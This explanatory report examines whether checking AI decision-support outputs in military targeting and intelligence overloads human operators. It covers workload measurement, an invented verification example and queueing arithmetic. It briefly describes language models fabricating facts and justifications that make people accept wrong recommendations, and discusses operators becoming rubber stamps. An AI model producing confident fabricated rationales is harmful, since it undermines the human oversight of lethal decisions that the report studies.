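# Cognitive overload from checking AI outputs in military decision-making

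## Which AI outputs military staff receive, and what checking one involves

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives alerts, assessments or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to find objects in drone video, propose targets, summarise intelligence and draft plans. The outputs are sometimes wrong, so someone has to check them, usually on top of a full-time job. Officers and researchers disagree about whether this checking overloads people.

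The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence from many sources for commanders. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, during the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, roughly 340 a day. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026) reports that staff in that campaign used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages. The main US policy on lethal autonomy does not cover such software, as *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out, so a lot depends on the people who read its output.

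### The operators and the data they already have

An operator is anyone who must act on a system's output: an intelligence analyst, a watchstander (the person on duty at a screen), a pilot, a staff officer or the commander. All of them had too much to read before AI arrived. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, report that by 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video. Before Project Maven, the 2017 programme behind today's system, people analysed such video by hand. Watching 4 million hours once would take 2,000 analysts a year, at 2,000 working hours each.

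Besides video, staff handle satellite images, intercepted communications and location data. A commander needs to know the position, condition and supplies of friendly units, and as much as possible of the same about the enemy's. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, describes how a staff without AI assembles this information. People review the sensor data themselves. One section follows radio signals and another follows supply movements, and they reconcile their findings through conversations and repeated briefings. Pfaff admits that this description is a deliberate straw man, since real headquarters have already partly moved on from it, but the complaint behind it is common. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials who introduced the tool in June 2026 described the Corps as "data-rich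 but information-poor". *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

### What the software gives them

The simplest output is an object detection, in which a vision model draws a box around a shape in an image and gives it a label such as "tank". The operator can check the detection by looking at the same image.

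A target nomination proposes considering a particular person, vehicle or building for attack, and it involves much more inference. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Israel's Lavender, a database that gives each person a risk score based on patterns of phone calls, social media connections and frequent changes of address. No single photograph or recording can confirm such a score. A companion system, Gospel, covers buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure.

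Military staff receive AI intelligence summaries as text. The company Primer, for instance, markets a tool that isolates Russian speech in intercepted audio, translates it into English and summarizes it in a few bullet points. Other products use large language models to draft briefings or answer an analyst's questions in plain English.

A course of action is a proposed plan for a military unit that sets out who moves where, when and in support of whom. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates such plans. Some developers also offer to forecast a plan's chance of success.

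Cyber alerts warn that activity on a computer network looks like an intrusion. For example, if an account logs in at an odd hour from an unfamiliar country, the watchstander has to work out whether an attacker has stolen a password or a colleague is travelling. Similar alerts exist outside network security. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that draws on satellites, radars and social media, can notify an operator when incoming data meet conditions the operator has set.

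### How the outputs go wrong

Misclassification is the most familiar error. A vision model's accuracy can drop when the scenery differs from its training examples. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to recognise flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston, which may then do badly in Germany or Russia. Wood and colleagues stress that errors also differ by product. A face-recognition system may match the wrong person, while a speech system with too little training on a local dialect may flag a harmless expression as suspicious. Experience with one tool therefore does not teach an operator which errors to expect from another.

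A system can also process its data correctly and still give a wrong answer because the input was bad. Units with poor communications may not transmit their position or status accurately. If a friendly company moved two hours ago and its report never got through, the map may still show it in the old place. The enemy also hides and deceives. A single sensor may flood the data stream from one area, so that both people and software give its data too much weight.

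Language models can also hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. They may fabricate reasons for a recommendation too, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Pfaff gives the example of the military planning platform Scale Donovan, which he says cannot do calculations over terrain and so guesses when asked about movement rates. Developers could fix that fault by connecting the model to mapping software, but it would be harder to make a guess look different from a calculated answer.

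Anyone who looks at a box labelled "tank" around a barn can see that it is wrong, but a false sentence in fluent text can have the same grammar, tone and layout as the true sentences around it. A standard report format makes the error even harder to notice. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed a false report about a Chinese ship. An analyst had used AI to put a chatbot's mistake about the ship's cargo into standard report form, according to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

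### Checking one summary, step by step

Checking, or verification, means comparing an AI output with evidence independent of it in order to find errors before acting. US military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for doing this with AI-generated information, CNN found, so practice varies. An invented case shows what the work consists of. Suppose that a language model gives a brigade's intelligence analyst this summary:

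> Between 02:00 and 04:30, twelve tanks moved into the woods north of the Karsa bridge. Intercepted radio traffic identifies them as part of the 3rd Tank Battalion. The bridge can bear their weight. The battalion will probably cross before dawn tomorrow.

The analyst first separates the four sentences into seven claims: how many vehicles, of what type, where, when, from which unit, what the bridge can carry, and what happens next. This is slower than ordinary reading, because someone reading for the gist doesn't notice that "tanks" is a separate claim. The analyst also has to keep the list on paper or in memory.

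The analyst then looks for the source of each claim. This takes a few clicks if the software links every sentence to the material behind it. Otherwise, the analyst has to search a video archive, an intercept log and an engineers' database while keeping the question in mind, so an interruption at this stage wastes a lot of time.

Comparison with independent evidence needs the most attention, and "independent" is the difficult word. A second report of twelve tanks adds nothing if its writer relied on the same video and the same detection software. Watching the video again tests the label, but cannot reveal that the video carries the wrong time or place. For that the analyst needs another sensor. In the invented case the comparison comes out like this:

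| Claim | Source | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve vehicles in the woods north of the bridge, 02:00 to 04:30 | Drone video | Radar images from a satellite at 01:50 and 04:40 | Consistent |
| All twelve are tanks | Label from a vision model | The analyst's own viewing of the video | Nine tanks, three fuel trucks |
| They belong to the 3rd Tank Battalion | Machine translation of an intercept | Original audio, with a linguist | The speaker mentions only "the third"; the model supplied the rest |
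| The bridge can carry tanks | Survey from fourteen months ago | Last week's damage report | Out of date: one span is cracked |
| The battalion will cross before dawn | None; the model inferred it | Nothing available yet | Unconfirmed |

The analyst then has to judge the remaining doubt. A cracked bridge span makes a crossing less likely unless the enemy has brought bridging equipment, which nobody has looked for. This step takes less searching and more reasoning, because the analyst has to keep several partly reliable facts in mind at once. How much doubt is acceptable depends on what the evidence will be used for. It is strong enough to justify sending a drone to look at the woods again, but much too weak to support telling the commander which battalion is there.

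Finally, the analyst accepts, corrects or rejects the summary. Here the analyst should correct it by keeping the location and time, changing the vehicle types, removing the battalion's name and marking the forecast as unsupported. Anyone who has already received the original needs the correction.

Tracing and comparing would take 21 minutes at three minutes a claim, and judging and rewriting might bring the total to half an hour. These figures, like the bridge, are invented, but they illustrate why the number of summaries matters. An analyst who gets two such summaries a day will hardly notice the time spent checking, but one who gets three an hour cannot check them all, even by doing nothing else.

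This procedure does not catch omissions. If the model left out an intercept in which an officer ordered the tanks to withdraw, none of the seven claims would lead the analyst to it. The analyst could find it only by reading the underlying reports, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Other outputs take more or less time to check. An operator can compare a "tank" label with the sensor data, often at a glance. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work, but staff can check the distances, fuel figures and troop positions that went into it. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, have a right answer that more data can help to find, while mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions, may never have one that anyone can confirm. A forecast's wording also affects how it can be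 checked. Probasco and colleagues contrast a bare "90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. An analyst can check the second by looking up those cases.

### Too much to read, too much to confirm

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task uses. Researchers often measure it with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. Overload occurs when demands exceed a person's mental capacity, so they perform worse or drop tasks.

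Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Checking AI outputs can improve or reduce situation awareness. The analyst at the Karsa bridge now knows those woods well, but has not looked at the rest of the front for half an hour.

Automation bias is relying on a machine so much that one follows its wrong advice or misses what it failed to flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct advice. An analyst would show algorithm aversion if they found the invented battalion and then rejected the whole summary, including the correct location.

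Data overload (too much to read) can fall while checking load (too much to confirm) rises. If the Karsa summary condensed forty reports, it reduced the reading to four sentences but added seven claims to verify. Pfaff expects a similar shift across a whole headquarters, with staff spending less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. He notes that human staff estimates are frequently wrong too, and somebody has always had to validate them.

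Most studies compare people working with an AI aid to people working without one, which measures the combined effect of less reading and more confirming. To isolate the burden of checking, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same aid and vary only how much they verify.

There are three competing views on whether AI outputs save operators more time than checking them takes. One is that checking overloads operators, because their jobs were already full, the software produces claims faster than people can trace them, and the time saved on reading is less than the time spent checking.

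Supporters of the technology think AI saves more effort than checking its outputs requires. Gallitelli, who also warns against relying on it too heavily, credits it with reducing the cognitive burden on commanders and staff. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes a hypothetical officer who receives only what the moment requires, "unburdened by data overload", and requests a strike on a suspected artillery position. The officer does not need the full feeds or layered reports, which are most of the material a check would use.

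The remaining view is that people under load stop checking AI outputs. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe the concern that decision-makers will become "rubber stamps" in fast-moving battles, and Pfaff argues that combat reduces people's capacity to vet AI output just when they are relying on it. If so, a workload score may be low only because nobody checked the outputs.

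## How mental workload is measured

Researchers cannot measure mental workload directly, so they infer it from people's own ratings, their performance on a second task, signals in the body, or where they look. All four measures can mislead, and some of their flaws are especially troublesome when the task is checking an AI system's output.

### Questionnaires and the NASA-TLX

Most workload studies use a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland derived its six scales from ratings of ten workload-related factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. Mental, physical and temporal demand describe what the task requires of a person, while effort, performance and frustration describe how the person responded to it. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*,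 Hart (2006) reviewed 550 studies involving the questionnaire, about a quarter of which examined automation or decision aids.

After finishing a task, the person marks a point on six lines, one for each scale. Each line has 20 equal intervals and is scored from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a high number there means the person thinks they did badly. According to NASA's instructions, this order has confused some people. Anyone who misreads the line and marks 90 for good performance will raise their workload score.

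The person also weights the scales. The six scales make 15 pairs, and for each pair the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15, the sum of the weights.

Suppose an analyst spends an hour checking AI summaries and then answers as follows:

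| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the work | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform as they did | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Performance | How well they did, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
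| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling and other bodily activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 315 | 15 | 1,005 |

The weighted score is 1,005 divided by 15, or 67.0. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives 315 divided by 6, or 52.5. They call this version the raw TLX.

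### Why scores from different studies rarely compare

The analyst's workload is the same in both calculations, so the gap of 14.5 points comes entirely from the scoring. Real data can show similar gaps. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) had seven people complete the full procedure after a chart-reading task, and their scores averaged 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) found a smaller gap across more than 700 simulator missions by 20 F/A-18 pilots, with averages of 47.0 weighted and 43.2 raw. Because the gap varies, nobody can convert one kind of score into the other by adding a fixed number of points.

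Much of the gap between the analyst's scores comes from physical demand. Desk work gets a very low rating on that scale, which lowers the raw average, while a weight of 0 removes it from the weighted score. Some researchers drop the scale altogether, which would give this analyst an average of 61.0. Mansikka and Virtanen recommend this for simulated fighter missions. When time is short, they would keep only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, which average 66.7 here. The same six answers can therefore yield 52.5, 61.0, 66.7 or 67.0. If one study reports a workload of 52 for staff without an AI aid and another reports 67 for staff with one, the difference may be due entirely to the scoring method.

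Even with identical scoring, two studies would not be fully comparable. Hart warns that people rate a task relative to what they have just been doing and to the range of tasks in the experiment. An hour of checking summaries will feel lighter after an hour of simulated air combat than after a break. *Design Matters* (2025) adds that researchers have no standard way to draw the scales or round the answers, and that differences in how they do so may bias results.

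Comparisons within one study are safer because everyone gets the same questionnaire and scoring, but the choice of formula can still reverse a finding. If a new version of the analyst's software raised mental demand from 80 to 90 but cut frustration from 50 to 30, the weighted score would rise from 67.0 to 69.0, while the raw score would fall from 52.5 to 50.8. An AI aid could plausibly raise mental demand and reduce frustration by taking over tedious searching and leaving the analyst with more to judge.

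Researchers disagree about whether to use the weighted or the raw formula. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two, in which the raw version was variously more, less or equally sensitive, and concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Pahr and Di Bartolomeo defend the weights because they show which kinds of demand a person thought mattered. Okkonen, Hakulinen and colleagues call the pairwise method "highly problematic" in *Design for AI-enhanced operator information ergonomics in a time-critical environment*, and Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues re-examine it in detail in *Weight watchers*.

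One problem is that the weights don't reflect how much more one factor matters than another. Anyone whose choices are consistent ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, whether they think mental demand matters slightly more than time pressure or ten times more. Mental demand can therefore never carry more than a third of the total weight. When Mansikka and Virtanen used a different weighting method, one of their pilots gave mental demand 49%. The simplest remedy is to publish all six ratings, so that readers can see where the load came from and calculate whichever average they need.

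The timing of a questionnaire can also cause problems. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen write in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance* that filling in a long questionnaire during a task is an extra task and can make people worse at the main one. If people fill it in afterwards, they may report either their average load or the worst moment. An analyst who had fifty quiet minutes and ten frantic ones could reasonably give a rating of 30 or 80. NASA's manual suggests collecting ratings while people watch a recording of the task, a method that lost little information in a helicopter simulation.

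The most serious limit of using workload ratings to study checking is that people rate only the work they did, which may not have included any checks.

### Performance on a second task

Researchers can also give people a minor task alongside the main one and record how quickly and accurately they do it. The idea is that people do the minor task with whatever capacity the main one leaves over, so slower answers mean a heavier main load. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Army, gives the example of a pilot answering spoken messages while flying. In another version, a "ready" prompt appears on the screen at intervals, and the researcher records how long the person takes to press a key.

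This method can reveal a difference that is not visible in results on the main task. Two analysts may find every error in a batch of summaries, yet only one has capacity left for an urgent message. The method also records load as it happens, without relying on anyone's memory or self-knowledge.

The extra job adds load of its own, though, and some people will neglect the main task to keep up with it. The choice of job also matters. According to multiple resource theory, as summarised in *Impact of Decision-Support Tools on Novice Workload in VR* (Yu, Rowan and colleagues, 2025), vision and hearing draw on separate pools of mental capacity. An analyst comparing two satellite images might therefore answer spoken prompts promptly while having no visual attention to spare.

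If analysts respond faster once they have an AI aid, the aid may have freed up mental capacity, or the analysts may have stopped checking for errors as carefully as they should. Researchers can tell which explanation is right only if they also record how many errors each analyst found.

### Heart, skin, pupils and brain

Sensors can record bodily signals continuously without interrupting anyone. A chest strap measures heart rate and heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats. Electrodes on the skin detect small changes in sweating. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and a newer method uses light to estimate blood oxygen levels in the front of the brain. Cameras can measure pupil width. Roth and colleagues conclude that heart measures and EEG correlate most strongly with workload, while results for pupil width and other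 eye measures are mixed.

Emotion, stress and sleepiness affect these signals as well as workload. An analyst's heart may beat faster over a target nomination than over a supply report because a mistake in the nomination could kill someone, even if the two take equal effort to check. Resting signals also differ so much between people that researchers have to compare each person's readings with their own baseline.

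Fatigue also makes workload harder to measure, because military staff are often tired and busy at once. In *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) note that in earlier research pupils widened under high workload and narrowed with fatigue. These effects partly cancel out, so a watchstander at the end of a hard night might have pupils of ordinary width. Most earlier studies had looked at workload or fatigue separately. Kelley and colleagues varied both, in laboratory tasks and simulated flight, and found pupil width especially sensitive to fatigue. That sensitivity may help a unit spot exhausted staff, but it makes pupil width a poorer measure of workload.

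*Continuous Cognitive Workload Assessment and Combined Metrics of Performance* (Bracken, Endsley and colleagues, 2020) describes how blood flow in the front of the brain increases as workload rises and a person becomes more engaged, then drops when the task gets too difficult and the person disengages. A low reading could therefore come from an analyst who finds checking AI outputs easy or from one who has given up on it.

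### Eye tracking

An eye tracker uses a camera to record where a person looks, for how long and in what order. Researchers count fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and add up the time spent on each part of a display. These measures are a weak gauge of workload. Kelley and colleagues note that studies have found both more and fewer fixations under high workload. Roth and colleagues think eye tracking is better at showing how people divide their attention.

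Eye tracking can also show, more directly than any questionnaire, whether people check AI outputs at all. In the invented Karsa bridge case, an eye tracker could show whether the analyst looked at the radar images after reading the claim about twelve vehicles or went straight to "accept".

A person can look at a radar image while thinking about something else, and a long look may mean careful comparison or confusion. Eye tracking also misses checks that don't involve the eyes, such as listening to the original audio with a linguist or remembering that an engineer mentioned a cracked span last week. Gaze data can show that someone never looked at the evidence on the screen, but a test with known errors is needed to show that those who looked compared it properly.

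### When felt workload and performance move apart

Roth and colleagues recommend using several kinds of measure together, and many studies do, but the measures often disagree. Researchers call it dissociation when felt workload and performance don't change together as expected, for example when people perform better but report no less load.

Harris and colleagues explain this by distinguishing task load, the amount of work a job requires, from workload, the load a person experiences. People put in as much effort as they think the job needs. In simulated air combat, pilots who poorly understood the tactical situation showed low workload and performed badly because they did not realise they needed to work harder. Similarly, an analyst who has no reason to suspect a fluent AI summary may not realise that it needs closer checking.

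Workload can also rise while performance stays level, because people make up for a harder task with extra effort until they have no spare capacity left. Hart notes that watching for rare events can carry a very high workload even though the task looks undemanding. This is relevant when someone has to watch for mistakes by an AI system that is right most of the time.

In a recent naval experiment by Yu and colleagues, different measures gave conflicting results. Thirty-three people with little damage-control experience each led a fire team through four five-minute scenarios in a virtual-reality simulation of a fire aboard ship. They had to classify the fire, watch for it reigniting, cut electrical power, have flammable material removed, report injuries and track the air supply of four team members. They had no decision aid in one scenario, and in the others they had text instructions on a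 head-up display, spoken instructions, or both. The researchers varied the order and scored everyone on tasks completed and errors made.

| Aid | Average performance score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.75 |
| Text | 80.74 |
| Text and speech | 82.31 |
| Speech | 86.64 |

All three aids improved performance, speech the most, by about 17% over no aid. NASA-TLX ratings, heart-rate variability and skin response showed no significant differences between the four conditions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the novices did not notice the extra demand of working without an aid. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill fail to recognise how badly they are doing.

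The study's own data cast doubt on that conclusion. After each scenario, participants also rated its difficulty on a five-point scale, with higher numbers meaning easier. They rated scenarios with the spoken aid easiest (3.21) and those with no aid hardest (2.67), so at least some of them noticed a difference. Perhaps the simple question detected a difference that was lost in averaging the six scales. Or perhaps participants worked equally hard in every scenario but got more done with the aids, which told them what to do next.

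The measures may also have been too insensitive to detect a difference. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that a rich virtual environment can make workload measures less sensitive, although they rule out this explanation in the results. Average simulator-sickness scores rose from 5.69 after the first run to 72.49 after the fourth. Varying the order kept this from favouring any one aid, but nausea could still have added a lot of noise to the ratings and bodily signals. The lack of a significant difference among 33 people is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

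The experiment compared work with and without an aid but had no condition in which people were told to check the instructions. It still gives a reason to be careful with questionnaires in studies of checking, especially with inexperienced staff. If the NASA-TLX can stay flat while performance changes by 17%, a flat score cannot establish that checking adds no burden.

### Combining workload and performance in one score

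Some researchers deal with the problem by merging the two measures into a cognitive-efficiency score, which shows how well people perform for the load they report. The method goes back to a 1993 paper on teaching methods by Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer. The formula is

E = (P − W) / √2

where P is standardised performance and W is standardised workload. To standardise a score, the researcher subtracts the sample's average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A value of +1 is then one standard deviation above average, whether the original unit was points or minutes. The √2 has a geometrical meaning. If one plots W along the bottom of a graph and P up the side, E is the distance from the diagonal line on which the two are equal.

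Suppose the analysts in an experiment find 70% of the planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and report an average workload of 50, with a standard deviation of 15. Four of them might score like this:

| Analyst | Errors found | P | Workload | W | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +1 | 50 | 0 | +0.71 |
| B | 80% | +1 | 65 | +1 | 0 |
| C | 60% | −1 | 35 | −1 | 0 |
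| D | 60% | −1 | 65 | +1 | −1.41 |

The formula rates analyst A the most efficient and D the least, as it should. But it gives B, who worked hard and found most of the errors, the same score as C, who did little and missed 40% of them, because it weights one standard deviation of performance the same as one standard deviation of effort. That weighting is hard to defend for a list of proposed targets, though it may be reasonable in a classroom, where learning a little less with much less strain is a fair trade.

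Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, applied an efficiency score that subtracts workload from performance to 28 US soldiers. The soldiers fought ten simulated missions, half of them with a system that suggested when to switch tasks. Performance was measured by how long a mission took. Mullins and Fiore left the performance question out of the NASA-TLX because performance is a different kind of thing from workload. Keeping it would also have put performance on both sides of the subtraction. They argue that a system that raises workload can still be worth having if results improve enough, and the score suits that argument. However, each score is relative to the sample's average, so an efficiency of +0.5 in one study can't be compared with +0.5 in another, and an entire group could be overloaded while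 half its members scored above zero.

### Whether any score marks the onset of overload

The NASA-TLX has no established score at which workload becomes too high, a limit engineers call a redline. Hart found that few studies had proposed one, and thought the field was still a long way from a redline that would hold across different tasks, since people's ratings are relative. For a different questionnaire, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, researchers have suggested a redline of about 40, give or take 10. A later estimate from a simulated air-to-ground combat task fell in the same range. This gives some support for a limit on that scale, but the limit cannot be applied to the NASA-TLX, which has different questions and scoring.

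Typical NASA-TLX scores show how hard it would be to choose a cutoff for overload. Hertzum, in *How Demanding Healthcare Work?*, combined results from 87 studies and found an average of 49 for clinicians in real-life settings, with nurses at 63 and physicians at 40. Fighter pilots in Mansikka and Virtanen's data averaged between 43 and 47 in simulated air battles. With a cutoff of 60, the average nurse would count as overloaded, while the average pilot would be well below the limit. Nurses may be overloaded, but their questionnaire scores alone can't establish it.

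Overload by definition involves worse performance or dropped tasks, so performance is the better measure of it. Harris and colleagues suggest that as a job gets harder, people first cope by using spare capacity, then their performance starts to slip, and eventually it is poor however hard they try. People with more capacity reach each stage later. A researcher studying analysts who check AI summaries could raise the number of summaries per hour step by step and record the rate at which missed errors or unfinished checks begin to increase. The result would apply to that kind of summary and to analysts with similar training. Measuring workload at the same time might give warning that analysts were compensating with extra effort, but the workload score would first need calibrating against their performance.

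### What it takes to isolate checking

A study could isolate the effect of checking by giving all participants the same AI summaries, with the same errors, on the same screen, and varying only whether, or how hard, they had to check them. In one condition, participants would use the summaries as given, perhaps after hearing that a colleague had already verified them. In another, they would have to compare each claim with independent evidence before accepting it. The number of summaries and the time allowed would stay the same, because otherwise the effects of working at a different pace could be mistaken for the effects of checking.

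The researchers could also vary verification complexity, meaning how many pieces of information and how much reasoning a check requires. One group might confirm a claim with a single image, while another would have to reconcile an image, an intercept and an old survey. If workload rose with each added source while the AI output stayed the same, checking would be the likely cause.

People told to check AI outputs may not do so. The study would need to record which sources each person opened, ideally with eye tracking, and plant errors in known places. Roth and colleagues recommend including scenarios where the technology fails and reviewing whether pilots notice. Without such evidence, if people told to check only clicked "confirmed", the results would wrongly suggest that checking takes little effort.

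Adding a third condition, with no AI aid, would show why the usual comparison is hard to interpret. Suppose workload averages 60 without the aid, 40 with the aid but no checking, and 58 with both the aid and checking. A study that included only the first and last conditions would show a reduction of 2 points, but not that the aid removed 20 points and checking added 18 back. An army with those figures might do better to make checking easier than to buy a more capable model, but it could not tell this from the 2-point difference alone.

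In Mullins and Fiore's experiment, commanders gained less efficiency from the system than drivers and gunners did. The researchers suggest this was because commanders still had to evaluate each suggestion before passing it on. That is plausible, but every commander who received suggestions also had to evaluate them, so the roles may have differed for some other reason. Okkonen and colleagues predict that operators who distrust an AI system will double-check it and have a higher workload as a result, but they have not tested this. An experimenter could do so by giving two groups identical outputs, telling one group that the system is less reliable, and measuring how much more that group checks the outputs and how much harder its members find the work.

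## The case that checking overloads operators

People who expect checking to overload operators rely on three premises: AI produces items faster than people can confirm them, each check draws on the same memory and attention as the operator's main task, and operators can't skip checks because they are accountable. If all three are true, operators will fall behind no matter how hard they work.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, applies the argument about speed to targeting. Most earlier military technology helped to inform or carry out a decision that a person made at human speed. Summers argues that AI now makes the judgment too, so quickly that people can neither challenge it nor follow its logic. Summers concludes that Western militaries cannot keep their present standard of oversight at that pace and will have to redesign it. Oliverio (2026), in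 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also doubted that human approval would be enough to ensure control.

Scientists have a similar problem. A language model can write a literature review in moments, but checking it may mean reading the original papers or running an experiment. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) calls this mismatch temporal asymmetry. It adds that an answer's length is a poor guide to how much checking it needs, since a short answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

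The premise about attention comes from research on people who supervise machines. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes people as "serial processors". They can switch quickly between complex problems but can solve only one at a time, so the others wait in a queue. Each switch takes some time because the person has to regain an understanding of the problem before working on it.

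Members of Congress have proposed making the check a legal duty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill from July, a commander or operator using an AI-enabled system to apply force would have to verify any target with a secondary source. That source could not be an AI system, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The duty would last five years. An operator bound by such a rule could not drop checks during a busy hour. According to an article from INSS, a research institute at the U.S. National Defense University, operators keep the authority to decide, but the tempo of operations leaves them less time to reflect.

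### The capacity arithmetic

Utilisation is the fraction of available time that an operator is busy. It equals the number of items arriving per hour multiplied by the time each takes, in hours. If a check takes 2 minutes, 20 items an hour need 40 minutes of work, a utilisation of 0.67. Forty items need 80 minutes, a utilisation of 1.33, so the operator falls behind by ten items every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 80 items are waiting, and a new arrival would wait 2 hours and 40 minutes.

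Delays become serious well before utilisation reaches 1, because items do not arrive at even intervals. The simplest queueing model has one operator and items that arrive at random around a steady average rate. Checking times also vary at random, with many short checks and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The mean wait before a check begins is

wait = t × u / (1 − u)

where t is the average time per check and u is utilisation. With 2-minute checks, this gives:

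| Items per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 1 minute |
| 20 | 0.67 | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 0.90 | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 0.97 | 58 minutes |
| 40 | 1.33 | Grows without limit |

Going from 20 items to 27 adds 35% to the work but makes the wait four and a half times as long. An operator with 20 free minutes an hour can catch up after several items arrive together, but one with only six usually can't catch up before the next cluster arrives.

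Military work departs from these assumptions in several ways, most of which make overload more likely. For example, the operator in the model has no duties besides checking. If other duties fill half of each hour, 15 checks fill the rest, and a sixteenth puts utilisation above 1.

The model also assumes that items arrive at a steady average rate, but Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe military operations as long periods of inactivity followed by intense periods of action. If 30 items arrive within ten minutes, the operator needs an hour to clear them, even if the average for the day is low.

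Some checks may also take far longer than the exponential pattern allows for. Suppose nine in ten checks take 1 minute and the rest take 11. The average is still 2 minutes, but the mean wait at 27 items an hour rises from 18 minutes to about 29.

Finally, items in the model can wait for ever, whereas a truck on a road will drive away. Some military systems set much tighter limits. In the automatic mode of the Patriot air-defence system, Cummings and colleagues write, operators have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire. Nobody can complete a 2-minute check in that time, even with nothing else to do. (Patriot in this mode acts unless someone objects, so it goes beyond decision support.)

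Other departures from the model help the operator. Several people can share a queue, and a busy person can work faster. But faster checks may be worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This research bears directly on checking because it concerns the time available for a review, not the presence of an aid. However, the examiners worked in an office and were not checking AI.

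The war with Iran gives a rough idea of how fast targets can arrive in practice. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration that AI-supported workflows helped US forces strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, an average of about 21 an hour. Checking each target for 2 minutes would keep one person busy 69% of the time. If each check took half an hour, as in the invented Karsa bridge case, the work would fully occupy between ten and eleven people.

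That is a small number for a force with 100,000 Maven users. The figure is probably too low because it leaves out the nominations that staff rejected, although staff may also have checked many of the targets before the war began. Still, the arithmetic is much stronger evidence that individuals will be overloaded than that a whole army will be. An army would run short of checkers only if the work depended on people it cannot quickly add, such as linguists, image analysts and legal advisers.

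### How busy an operator can be

A person who is busy every minute of the hour has no time to notice anything new, so the practical limit must be below 1. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With 2-minute checks and no other duties, a 70% limit would allow 21 items an hour. If other duties took half of each hour, the operator would have 12 minutes left for checking, enough for six items.

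In one of those studies, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight to urgent targets. The missiles flew themselves, so the operators made only high-level decisions. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and new targets appeared every two or four minutes. People with 16 missiles performed significantly worse than those with 8 or 12, and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and colleagues report that this happened at both target rates.

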